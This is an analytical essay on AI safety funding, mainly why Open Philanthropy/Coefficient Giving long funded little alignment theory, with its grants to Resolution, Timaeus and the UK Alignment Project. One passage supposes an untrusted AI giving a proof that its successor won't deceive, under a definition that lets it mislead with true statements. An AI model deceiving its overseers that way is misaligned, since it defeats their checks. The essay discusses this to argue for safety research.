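Coefficient Giving's other reasons for spending faster, shorter timelines and the prospect of new donors, would apply to any large, capable organisation. It wanted organisations to be ready to use the new money. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned stock market flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean close to $40 billion. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, said nobody knew how much of it would come to Coefficient Giving. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so a funder that expects to have more money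 than good places to spend it has a reason to build large organisations early.

Coefficient Giving backed a second new theory organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman co-founded and serves as scientific director. Hemmadi (2026) reported its launch on 8 September and its aim of developing precise methods for quantifying AI risks. Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal in July, then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will hold seminars and working groups to teach mathematicians existing theory, and will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no results yet by which to judge the initial $10 million.

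These two grants greatly increased theory's share of the portfolio. In 2025 the listed theory grants made up about 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and field-building. In 2026 the $108 million for Resolution and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute come to nearly 12 per cent of $1 billion. Even if only half of Resolution's money goes to theory, the share is about 6 per cent. Without Resolution it would be 1 per cent again, so almost all of the visible shift towards theory depends on the decision to fund Resolution.

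### What the grant means under each explanation

A lack of expertise might explain the absence of large theory grants, though a lack of staff time never did. Before Mendel joined, perhaps nobody on the team could have judged whether Resolution's plan made mathematical sense. Still, six weeks is a short time to examine five areas of theory in depth, and the funder may have relied mostly on the founders' track records.

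A considered sceptic who doubted theory because it was too slow would have had good reason to reconsider once AI systems began proving old conjectures. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy had already said that AI assistants might speed up fundamental research enough to matter. The same evidence should have mattered much less to a sceptic who thought theory had little to do with real networks, because proving irrelevant theorems faster wouldn't help. Resolution partly answers this concern by testing its theories on trained models, but its founders couldn't point to an existing theory that had changed how companies train the most advanced systems.

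Open Philanthropy may have had too few theory projects to fund. The founders wrote that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. If that was the obstacle, Coefficient Giving quickly funded the first one to appear. There was no general shortage of people who wanted to do alignment research. A grant programme run by Irving's former team received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round and chose 60 of them, according to UK AISI. But those applications covered experimental as well as theoretical work, and people who apply for research grants may not want to run an organisation. Open Philanthropy could also have asked ARC or Timaeus years earlier what they would do with ten times the money, a question it later encouraged other grantees to consider.

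If the explanation is comparative advantage, we would expect Coefficient Giving to support theory institutes and smaller funders to support individuals. Only a very large funder could have paid for Resolution without other funders, since the full grant is more than four times what SFF gave in all of 2025.

A new colleague can reveal good work that a team had been missing, and the grant may be an example. But a team that still couldn't judge theory well could also have made it, because grantmakers don't need to follow the mathematics to recognise the recipients' records. Irving had led research at two famous AI companies and worked inside a government as an adviser, and Tsimerman had just won the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Grants to unknown researchers would be better evidence that the team had started to find work it used to miss.

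The largest AI safety grant in the organisation's history went to a theory-centred group. Staff would have found it hard to make that grant if Good Ventures, which was due to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026, had objected to theory as such. But another donor might have paid for some of it, and the announcements don't name the donors. At most, the grant is evidence against a ban on theory grants in 2026. Good Ventures could have been less willing to fund theory earlier.

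The grant is about equally likely under most of these explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them. It does count against the view that Coefficient Giving had permanently rejected all alignment theory.

### Several changes at once

| What changed | How much | Likely effect on theory grants |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Technical team tripled in a year and included a theorist | More theory that the team could find and judge |
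| Money | Technical safety, security and field-building went from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or more | A lower standard for work of every kind |
| Expected timelines | The head of AI safety grantmaking came to expect transformative AI sooner | More urgency, but less patience with slow research |
| AI's mathematical ability | Models settled several long-standing conjectures in 2026 | Faster theory, possibly fast enough to matter |
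| The applicant | A well-known founder with a plan for 40 to 80 staff | Less need for expert judgement, and room for one very large grant |

The order of events helps a little in telling these causes apart. Mendel joined before AI systems were settling famous conjectures and before the budget reached $1 billion, so the 2025 grants are better evidence of what his expertise changed. Those grants were small, and the much larger grants of 2026 came after every change in the table.

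Some of the changes also depended on one another. Irving and his colleagues could propose a large organisation because AI could do more of the work and because they expected funders to have more money. Shorter timelines made AI-assisted theory look more urgent to people who believed it could be fast. If any one of several changes had been missing, the grant might not have happened.

Comparing the Resolution grant with proposals that Coefficient Giving turned down in the same months would help show whether it had a new preference for theory. If it had refused an experimental group of similar size and standing in order to fund Resolution, that would suggest it did. But it gave Redwood more than $70 million at about the same time, so it may simply have been funding every large organisation it trusted.

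### Small projects in agent foundations

None of this shows that an independent researcher with a proposal in agent foundations now has a better chance of funding. Resolution lists agent foundations as one topic under game theory, one of five broad areas it might cover. The final choice of areas depends on which research directors join. The founders also expect that some ideas from agent foundations could be applied to existing language models, which may not suit a researcher who values the subject because it doesn't depend on how AI is built.

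Resolution also doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledged that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, and that they might hire experienced people whom smaller groups need. Their regranting budget could offset some of the harm, but Resolution hasn't said how large the budget is, and has promised it for shared infrastructure as well as research.

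Coefficient Giving has been moving towards larger projects. Its *Project Tailwind* is a search for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, with scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. In its September update, the organisation said it would keep declining many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. MATS lists two programme officers on the technical team, Mendel and Max Nadeau, as mentors. Mendel came from Apollo Research, and Nadeau had worked on robustness and interpretability. Neither has a background in agent foundations, although Mendel's mathematical training brings him closer to it than most grantmakers.

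The LTFF, which closed in August 2026, made grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, according to Manifund. $160 million would pay for 800 grants of $200,000. EA Funds started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million and appealed for more. Coefficient Giving made its record grant to alignment theory in the same year that individual theorists lost one of the main funds they could apply to.

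## What other funders chose to do

In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, an AI governance grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct some misconceptions about the organization. He wrote that it had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that it very often declined good work because another funder suited the work better or because staff had other priorities that quarter. Outsiders couldn't tell from a refusal why Open Philanthropy had declined, he wrote, and most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

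This is the argument from comparative advantage, but Muehlhauser never mentioned alignment theory. His examples of work that suited other funders came mostly from policy. Some groups outside the United States should have local support, some organisations want a funder with no ties to AI companies, and Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. These reasons have little to do with theorists. He also mentioned scale and speed, which matter to a theorist who needs a small sum quickly but don't explain passing over a theory organisation that could use $2 million.

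His warning about guesses is a reason not to infer contempt for theory from a rejection letter. In another comment, posted as lukeprog, he said Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would again, depending on how much more money ARC could use. But he worked on governance, and the technical team made its own choices.

Muehlhauser said his colleagues also advised more than 20 other donors, who turned down most of the projects recommended to them, but that the projects often found funding anyway. This can happen when a project is recommended to several donors. If five donors each independently accept one recommendation in five, the chance that at least one accepts a given project is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. But if they all turn down theory for the same reason, a theorist's chance could be as low as 20 per cent.

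Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. He thought most projects that Open Philanthropy liked but didn't send to Good Ventures went unfunded, though he said it wouldn't surprise him much if 60 per cent had found funding. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 per cent figure, especially for his own team. Neither gave numbers for technical research.

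### Four people and a six-month project

Manifund's grant to Timaeus is a better test, because it shows a small funder doing something a large one would have found hard. In 2023 the founders of Timaeus asked for money to study phase transitions, moments in training when a network's internal structure changes abruptly. Singular learning theory suggests that such changes occur, but nobody knew how common they were in real networks. In their proposal on Manifund, the founders promised only to find out within six months whether the research was worth continuing. They had no other money yet, but had applied to SFF and another fund, Lightspeed. They didn't mention applying to Open Philanthropy.

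Four regrantors gave a total of $143,200. One was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who knew how the founder, Jesse Hoogland, worked because he had mentored him at MATS. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025), who works at Manifund, describes this as the ideal case for Manifund because donors could already see that Hubinger was an expert, and regranting let them also use his private knowledge of other people. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who both work on agent foundations, also endorsed the research.

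Comparative advantage explains this case well. The grant was less than a tenth the size of Open Philanthropy's average, and a programme officer who had never met Hoogland would have needed much longer to decide on it. But the advantage was that Hubinger knew Hoogland, and any funder could have given Hubinger a budget.

By October the group had launched as an organisation, Timaeus, and announced that it could use another $500,000. SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn. Manifund thinks public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably helped. Hoogland has said that the first grant let his team start months earlier, and that he was pretty sure it played a significant role in winning the later ones.

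Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports two Open Philanthropy grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Only the $1.5 million grant matches the public grant records. If the $2 million grant is additional, Open Philanthropy's clear grants to theory that year totalled about $5.2 million instead of $3.2 million, still only 3 per cent of its technical budget.

### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

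Manifund (2026) tells potential donors that its early grant to Timaeus alone made its whole regranting programme worth it. After Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, Manifund calculated what the grant would have been worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. On that basis, Manifund's $143,200 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting to date.

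The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Value of Manifund's $143,200 |
|---|---|
| As Manifund calculated it | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets a tenth of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed part of the grant counts | $5.16 million |
| Each later year's funding dilutes earlier stakes by a fifth | $3.9 million |

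The fourth row uses the $108 million that Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes as the base, and Manifund falls just short of breaking even. In the last row, the comparison with startups is more literal. Startups usually issue new shares when they raise money, so earlier investors own a smaller fraction of the company. After three more years of funding, the 2023 investors would keep 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of their original fraction.

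The comparison would be flawed even with better assumptions. Investors value a share for the profits they expect from it, whereas Resolution's $160 million is a cost that somebody hopes will produce useful research. If Resolution discovers nothing, Manifund's calculation still gives $7.6 million. The calculation also measures success by Coefficient Giving's decisions, so a brilliant project that Coefficient Giving never funded would score zero. That is strange for a programme that, in Richardson's words, looks for "opportunities OpenPhil might miss".

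Manifund chose this example because it had succeeded. That is fair in itself, since a funder of long shots expects a few successes to make up for many failures, and Manifund did compare the success with the cost of all its regrants. But the success might have been luck. Suppose one early grant in 200 leads to a windfall, no matter who makes it. A funder that makes 50 such grants has a 22 per cent chance of at least one windfall, and five such funders have a 71 per cent chance of at least one between them. One of them would therefore probably have a success like Manifund's to report, even if none had any skill at choosing grants.

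Richardson also thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later money anyway. Even if Timaeus was worth $32 million, the grant returned $5.2 million in value only if it raised the group's chance of getting started by at least 16 percentage points. Richardson's view is compatible with an increase that large, but is hardly evidence for it. It is safer to say that four people who knew the field helped a theory group start several months early. How much that was worth depends on what the group has learned about neural networks.

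A later Manifund project by Timaeus achieved less. Timaeus requested $670,000 for four pieces of research and received $80,680, or 12 per cent. According to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, one piece contributed to a study that the group never published. Timaeus didn't build a planned backdoor detector, though other researchers completed a similar project, and it didn't do the jailbreaking study. The remaining piece led to a position paper and a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Timaeus blamed the funding shortfall and ordinary changes in research direction.

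The shortfall matters for comparative advantage because small donors could discover a theory group but couldn't pay for it to grow. When it launched, Timaeus hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in 2024 if its research went well. The top of that range is nearly as much as Manifund has ever spent on regranting.

### Large funders that backed theory

If theory suited only small funders, other large ones should have avoided it too. Two British public bodies didn't.

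UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.) By February 2026 the project had £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and it awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million to 60 projects. The average grant was about £450,000, several times a typical regrant but well below Open Philanthropy's average.

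UK AISI said it deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Its *Our priority research areas* lists them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The first five, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Interpretability and benchmarks are further down the list.

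Some of the awards are plainly for theory. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Two groups of economists also won grants. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports an award to Smolin and Piotr Dworczak for work on how people and AI systems should interact when their aims differ.

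Other projects mix theory with experiment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test whether this makes real training easier to predict and steer. Open Philanthropy had also funded Ganguli through its 2021 call, so the two funders' tastes overlapped.

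AISI hasn't published what share of the roughly $36 million fund went to theory. If only a fifth did, one round would have provided about $7.2 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's clear direct grants to theory from 2021 to 2025, even with the extra $2 million for Timaeus.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to build mathematical tools that AI agents can use to produce software and other work with a proof of correctness. One strand is theoretical research on how to extend the range of systems that people can model formally and prove things about, as described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists grants for work on the logic of programs that involve chance. Much of this research is about checking an AI system's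 output rather than its goals, so it lies at the edge of alignment theory. ARIA gives no separate total for the theoretical strand.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to build specialised AI systems and put more effort into the mathematical tools, because AI was advancing faster than it had expected (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Faster progress made the specialised systems seem redundant, since general-purpose models could soon do the same work. Theory remained a named part of the programme. By May 2026, ARIA had also chosen cybersecurity as the main application, according to *Safeguarded AI*.

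Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also backed the Alignment Project. Without a breakdown of its contribution, we can infer little from this about the foundation's view of theory.

### Comparative advantage as a reason to pay

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their best models and a lot of computing, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful research. OpenAI wanted outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas, including some that would matter if today's methods stopped working. The sum is small for OpenAI, and a company criticized over safety has other reasons to make such a gift. Still, OpenAI helped pay for the work it was leaving to others, as the argument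 from comparative advantage requires.

Geoffrey Irving, who led the Alignment Project at AISI, described in *Reflections on AISI* how comparative advantage can distort judgement. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly there, and the people who do it can easily come to think it's the research that matters. Irving was writing about AI companies, but a funder's staff who left theory to others for good reasons could likewise come to think it unimportant.

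### Where the expert judgement came from

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, too many for a few generalists to judge. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then studied the full proposals. The fund's advisers included experimentalists such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, as well as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the complexity theorist Andrea Lincoln, who both told UK AISI that they favoured provable guarantees.

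If each first reading took two hours and each full assessment took 20, the whole review would have taken about 3,600 hours. That is $10,000 granted per hour, less than half the rate at which Open Philanthropy's technical team was granting money in 2025. But many of those hours came from AISI's own researchers and outside reviewers, who weren't giving up other grantmaking. Open Philanthropy could have brought in experts in the same way, as it had when it reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016.

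OpenAI needed even less expertise, because it added money to a selection process already under way and had no say in the choices. ARIA put a specialist, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, in charge of a whole programme, and he chose theoretical projects through open calls. Large funders therefore had at least three ways to make up for a shortage of in-house theorists.

In each case, someone who already valued theory had a large say in where the money went. Irving had helped invent debate as a safety method, and Dalrymple had designed a programme around mathematical proof. Their choices show that a large organisation can fund theory, but they aren't neutral judgements about whether one should.

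The judgements were also not independent. Hubinger mentored Hoogland, funded him and then became an adviser to Timaeus. Dalrymple advised Timaeus too. AISI gave Timaeus a grant before people from both founded Resolution. This isn't improper in a small field, where the people best able to judge a project often know its founders. But when Manifund, AISI and Coefficient Giving all back the same group, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

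### A division of labour that nobody arranged

Muehlhauser described an effort to find other donors for work that didn't suit Good Ventures. There is no sign of a similar agreement for theory, in which small funders would cover it and Open Philanthropy would make sure they could. Manifund instead describes "funder chicken," in which each funder waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money. One commenter on Manifund's calculation recalled reading that SFF's grantmakers were less likely to support a project if they thought Coefficient Giving would.

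Waiting can leave good projects unfunded even when every funder likes them. Suppose two funders each value a project at *V*, which is twice its cost *c*, and neither knows what the other will do. A funder gains *V* − *c* by paying and *pV* by waiting, where *p* is the chance that the other pays. The two choices are equally good when *p* = 1 − *c*/*V*, which is one-half here. If both funders pay with that probability, a quarter of such projects get nothing. The same commenter suggested that a large funder should repay any small one that paid first, which would remove the reason to wait. SFF already does a version of this for some of its early grants.

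Irving (2025) announced in November that the Alignment Project had about 100 very promising proposals and was £13 million to £17 million short of the money to fund them. The shortfall equalled 11 to 14 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety that year. Irving's team had already sifted the applications, so a contribution would have taken very little of Coefficient Giving's staff time. OpenAI and Microsoft were among those that joined the project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Coefficient Giving isn't among the backers named in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

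Open Philanthropy may have supported some of the applicants directly, or thought its money would do more good elsewhere, and the proposals included plenty of experimental work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had a 50 per cent chance of joining if it left theory to others mainly because of comparative advantage, and a 20 per cent chance if it was sceptical of theory. The chance of it not joining would then be 50 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, so its absence favours scepticism by a ratio of 1.6. This is modest evidence against comparative advantage, the explanation that Muehlhauser's statement supports.

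The small funders couldn't have closed that gap either. The LTFF was already short of money for its ordinary applicants in 2023, and £13 million is about half of what SFF gave in 2025. Comparative advantage can justify leaving a $143,000 grant to Manifund, but not leaving theory as a whole to funders that didn't have the money for it.

The Alignment Project was due to open a second round in the summer of 2026. AISI now says, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Irving, who left for family reasons, and several of his colleagues are now at Resolution. If there was no second round because they left, one of the few large sources of money for outside theorists depended on a handful of people staying in their jobs.

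## Critics' evidence for a blind spot

Some critics think Open Philanthropy neglected theory because it couldn't see what theory was for. One commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode about the organisation, suspected that its staff couldn't judge grants well and did things that merely looked like evaluation. The commenter blamed the donors, saying they couldn't judge grants either and so hired people to suit their own taste.

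This was a guess, and it combines three claims that need different evidence. Staff may lack the technical knowledge to judge theory, which a new colleague could supply. Even if they have that knowledge, their methods may favour work with quick, visible results. Or the donor's preferences may limit what they recommend, and a new colleague couldn't overrule the donor.

### Do the grantmakers understand the research?

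The most useful testimony about staff knowledge comes from a critic who partly changed their mind after three calls with Coefficient Giving. The critic had earlier published a post that was fairly critical of Coefficient Giving and almost every other funder, and described the calls in a comment on Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). The critic now thought the organisation was "institutionally capable" of funding what people with strong technical models of the hard parts of alignment consider helpful, but mostly didn't because most of its grantmakers lacked those models. In the critic's view, Mendel and some others had a fair amount of that understanding.

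The critic attributed this partly to inertia, but mostly to grantmakers having too few of the right conversations. Most people who talk to a grantmaker want money for a particular project, so the grantmaker has good reason to discount what they say about the field. Many people with the relevant knowledge also can't describe the case for experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, and grantmakers who hear a caricature of their own view are unlikely to trust the speaker on anything else.

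The critic guessed that one grantmaker with the right understanding could roughly double the amount of money that Coefficient Giving directs really well, and sent the organization a list of about ten candidates. Many of them didn't want to give up research but were interested in regranting.

This account fits a shortage of expertise about as well as it fits a blind spot. Open Philanthropy's staff had already warned in the 2025 call that they might not recognise a good proposal on agency. A funder that knows about such a gap can hire or delegate to cover it. The gap is a blind spot only if the funder badly underestimates how much it is missing.

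The criticism also depends on what counts as a strong technical model, which the critic seems to have taken to mean the understanding shared by the most experienced people in one community. A grantmaker who had studied those people's arguments and rejected them might therefore look to the critic like someone who had never understood them.

Another commenter on the podcast had read through about four years of Open Philanthropy's grants and thought that almost all the grants that might plausibly help with superintelligence dated from before co-founder Holden Karnofsky left. That roughly matches the decline in theory grants, but the commenter gave no list, so nobody can check which grants counted.

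A published review of grantmakers' backgrounds is less relevant than it looks. Its author, who had run an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, looked at AI safety staff at Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. Six had worked at mainstream charities, one of them for a decade as a chief development officer, but the author found nobody who had made grants for a funder outside the effective altruism movement.

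The author's complaint was that funders favoured research over political advocacy. The author had earlier counted four academic-style thinkers for every advocate on the grantmaking teams, but had not counted mathematicians. A lack of outside grantmaking experience can't explain why Open Philanthropy behaved differently from SFF and the LTFF, which did fund theory, because all five funders lacked it. It would be more useful to know how many of each funder's staff can follow a proof in learning theory. At Coefficient Giving in November 2025, at least one of the three technical grant investigators, Mendel, had a background in mathematical theory.

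John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, viewed private funders more favorably in a 2023 discussion of alignment funding. He argued that they had generally understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before most people did, and could therefore pick out useful work. He thought politicians couldn't, and would spend money blindly or defer to whichever experts the typical researcher admired. He would rather the field had no money than public money. Another participant disagreed about private funders, believing from conversations with them that they mostly relied on superficial markers and rarely went deep into technical details.

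Neither of them distinguished Open Philanthropy from the smaller funders. Wentworth's prediction about governments also looks too pessimistic so far. The British government's Alignment Project supported a good deal of theory after specialists read the proposals, which suggests that who reads them matters more than whether the money is public.

### Do the methods favour quick results?

Wentworth's deeper worry was that a funder that looks for good feedback will tend to miss the problems that might actually kill everyone. Research is easiest to judge when experiments quickly show whether it worked. But if a problem gives such clear signals, he argued, people can see it coming and will probably fix it without much special research. He concluded that the problems that might kill everyone are the ones that give poor feedback.

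Wentworth thought that members of a field with no good test of progress can come to admire useless work. This could happen to a community of theorists as easily as to a large publicly funded field. A funder still needs to tell a neglected insight from a dead end, and poor feedback makes that harder for everybody, including the critics.

Another criticism was that Open Philanthropy seemed to be paying for techniques that work on current models, in the hope that they would make a roughly human-level AI trustworthy enough to finish alignment research. Academics can make progress on such techniques without understanding the whole problem, and a funder can assess the results fairly easily. But the critic thought the techniques certainly wouldn't work on superintelligence, so the plan depended on the AI's own research. To get a safe answer from the AI, people would need to understand the question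 much better than they do now, which takes mathematics and philosophy.

Suppose developers ask such an AI to prove that its successor will never deceive them. The AI supplies a definition of deception and a proof, and a proof checker confirms every step. The developers still don't know whether the definition covers misleading people with true statements. If it doesn't, the successor can deceive them even though the proof is valid. Somebody has to judge the definition, and an AI that nobody fully trusts is a poor choice for that.

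The argument supports this kind of theory much more than theory in general. If 50 theorists work for three years, they do 150 person-years of research. AI systems equal to, say, 10,000 theorists would do as much in under six days. So if the plan works, most theory that people do beforehand will save very little time. Their theory matters mainly for work they can't safely leave to AI, such as stating the question and recognising a good answer.

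A defender of experiments could reply that people needn't hand everything over to AI at once. They could ask it for small improvements, test each one on systems they can still check, and develop the theory as they go. The critic doubted there would be time for this, because a system able to make a serious attempt at alignment would probably also be able to set off runaway progress in AI.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call acknowledged the need for theory, so the funder hadn't overlooked it. The critic and the funder appear to have agreed that somebody must do the theory, but they differed over how much of it people have to do before they can rely on AI.

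The critic also thought Open Philanthropy's size made its neglect of theory harmful. Other donors might assume it was taking care of technical research, and people who wanted to do theory took jobs they considered useless because those were the jobs with funding. The critic had recently met two people who had more or less burned out this way, and thought the omission could plausibly make the funder's AI safety grants harmful overall. Two cases are weak evidence for such a large claim. At least one other funder, UK AISI, was not misled, since it deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

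Better evidence about the funder's methods came from Claire Zabel, who led its team that supported the effective altruism community. In 2022 she published a list of her mistakes, in which she wished she had argued harder for certain opportunities that were "promising, but difficult to evaluate". She wrote that she had held back partly because it is unpleasant to champion an uncertain grant on little evidence when it has a reasonable chance of going badly, and because she worried about her reputation.

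Zabel also worried about "measurability bias", her term for favouring grants with impressive numbers or credentials. Grantmakers might be drawn to such grants themselves, or might favour them because other people reward results that sound good. She expected the risk to increase as her team grew, since she would have to rely more on trust and metrics and less on her own view of each project.

Zabel wrote only about her own team, which tried to bring more people into the field and didn't fund research directly. But the team had some connection with theory. Asya Bergal, who helped run the 2021 call for deep learning projects, joined the team that year, and teams like Zabel's took over the work of the committee that had set MIRI's grants.

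Another of Zabel's admissions bears more closely on theorists. She said she flinched from the pessimistic forecasts of people at MIRI, who thought that most or all plans for aligning AI had little hope. Large parts of their reasoning made sense to her when she examined it. But someone in her position could do little good in the futures they described, and she worried that finding this demotivating led her to underestimate how likely those futures were.

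This is direct evidence that a grantmaker can turn away from a view for reasons unrelated to its merits. But Zabel had noticed the problem, and someone can reject MIRI's forecasts while admiring its mathematics.

Theory can also lose out without any bias, because it is harder to judge. Suppose the quality of theoretical and experimental proposals follows the same bell curve, and the funder wants those at least one standard deviation above average, about 16 per cent of each kind. It can't observe quality directly, so it reasonably assumes a proposal is average unless it has reliable evidence otherwise. If its evidence explains 80 per cent of the variation in quality among experiments but 20 per cent among theory proposals, about 13 per cent of experiments will look good enough, compared with 1.3 per cent of theory proposals.

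So the funder approves experiments at ten times the rate of theory, although the theory is just as good. It has made the best use of its evidence, and a colleague better at judging theory would narrow the gap. A funder with measurability bias would do worse, because it would treat the lack of impressive evidence as a sign of poor work.

The census recommended that AI safety funders publish scoring criteria and explain in writing any grant that departed from them. Its author had spent five years helping to score applications for homelessness services, where a programme might earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Scoring would make funders' decisions easier to criticise, but it could easily hurt theory, and so might worsen another critic's complaint. A housing programme can count its insured clients, while a theorist has little to count except papers and citations.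 The author conceded that such counts are weak evidence of whether research on AI governance has reduced the danger.

### Did the donor narrow the choices?

Oliver Habryka has made the most detailed case that the donor, Moskovitz, was the problem. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason and has long worried about AI. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be good and pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

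The hosts warned that the episode was pretty one-sided, and Habryka was unhappy about that too. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

Good Ventures explained its 2024 withdrawal differently. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, its leaders had taken on too many causes and wanted to concentrate on those they believed in more and had time for. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It cut less than 10 per cent of any one focus area.

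Alexander Berger passed on the news in June 2024 in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the grantees and said his staff would face more constraints. He also invited other donors to support research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern, which his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund.

In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz accepted that reputation was part of the reason but objected to reducing everything to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he felt responsible for what his grants led to. He had disagreed with the outcomes of past grants too often to trust the staff's judgement by default. His comments support Habryka's claim that the donor was constraining the staff, though they give a wider set of reasons.

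None of this shows that Good Ventures restricted alignment theory. Berger and other participants named digital minds, wild animals, farmed invertebrates and gene editing among the restricted areas. Habryka's complaints were mostly about rationalist community projects and right-of-centre policy work. When Good Ventures relaxed some restrictions in October 2025, the areas it reopened were digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller ones such as futurism, and theory wasn't among them either.

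Habryka came closest to a claim about theory when he named MIRI and decision theory among the unusual things that had drawn other wealthy donors to the field. He feared the withdrawals would weaken this kind of work. But he was describing a general pattern, and he said he didn't know the full list of what Good Ventures had dropped.

The size of the withdrawal doesn't settle the question, because theory was receiving less than $0.7 million a year by then, and a small cut to a large programme could have removed all of it. The dates are more informative, since direct support for theory fell sharply in early 2022, more than a year before the change Habryka describes. Good Ventures also paid for the grants to Timaeus and Aaronson's group in 2025, after the withdrawal. Moskovitz said he wanted to give more of his limited attention to AI safety, which was one reason to drop other things.

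Theory could still have suffered indirectly. Agent foundations developed around MIRI and LessWrong, so a grantmaker who avoided the rationalist community would probably meet fewer theorists. Habryka also suggested that staff need to stay aligned with their main donor, and that this makes their own estimates less accurate wherever the donor has strong feelings about reputation. Moskovitz said he had never intended a chilling effect but accepted, from Habryka's description of how staff felt, that there was one. A paper on logical uncertainty is unlikely to embarrass a donor, though a conference with controversial guests might. An example of staff dropping a theory project over reputational concerns would make the case much stronger.

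Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This is more than any single grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy. Technical research was MIRI's main focus only until about 2022, so this wasn't a theory grant. But MIRI is the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, and its leaders are among the bluntest people in the field. A donor determined to avoid them wouldn't have made the gift, though Moskovitz may have felt differently in 2023.

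### Weighing the testimony

Most of the critics have a stake in the dispute. Many do the work they want funded, or have friends who do. Habryka's organisation lost its funding from Open Philanthropy, and he has spoken of his grievances. That is a reason to check his claims, but he also knew many of the staff and had heard things that outsiders hadn't.

Habryka's criticism of Open Philanthropy also extends beyond the donor's constraints. When a listener summarised him as saying that the organisation would do fine without them, he disagreed. He considered the constraints important, but thought the organisation had made other grievous mistakes and that its overall effect would probably have been bad even without the constraints.

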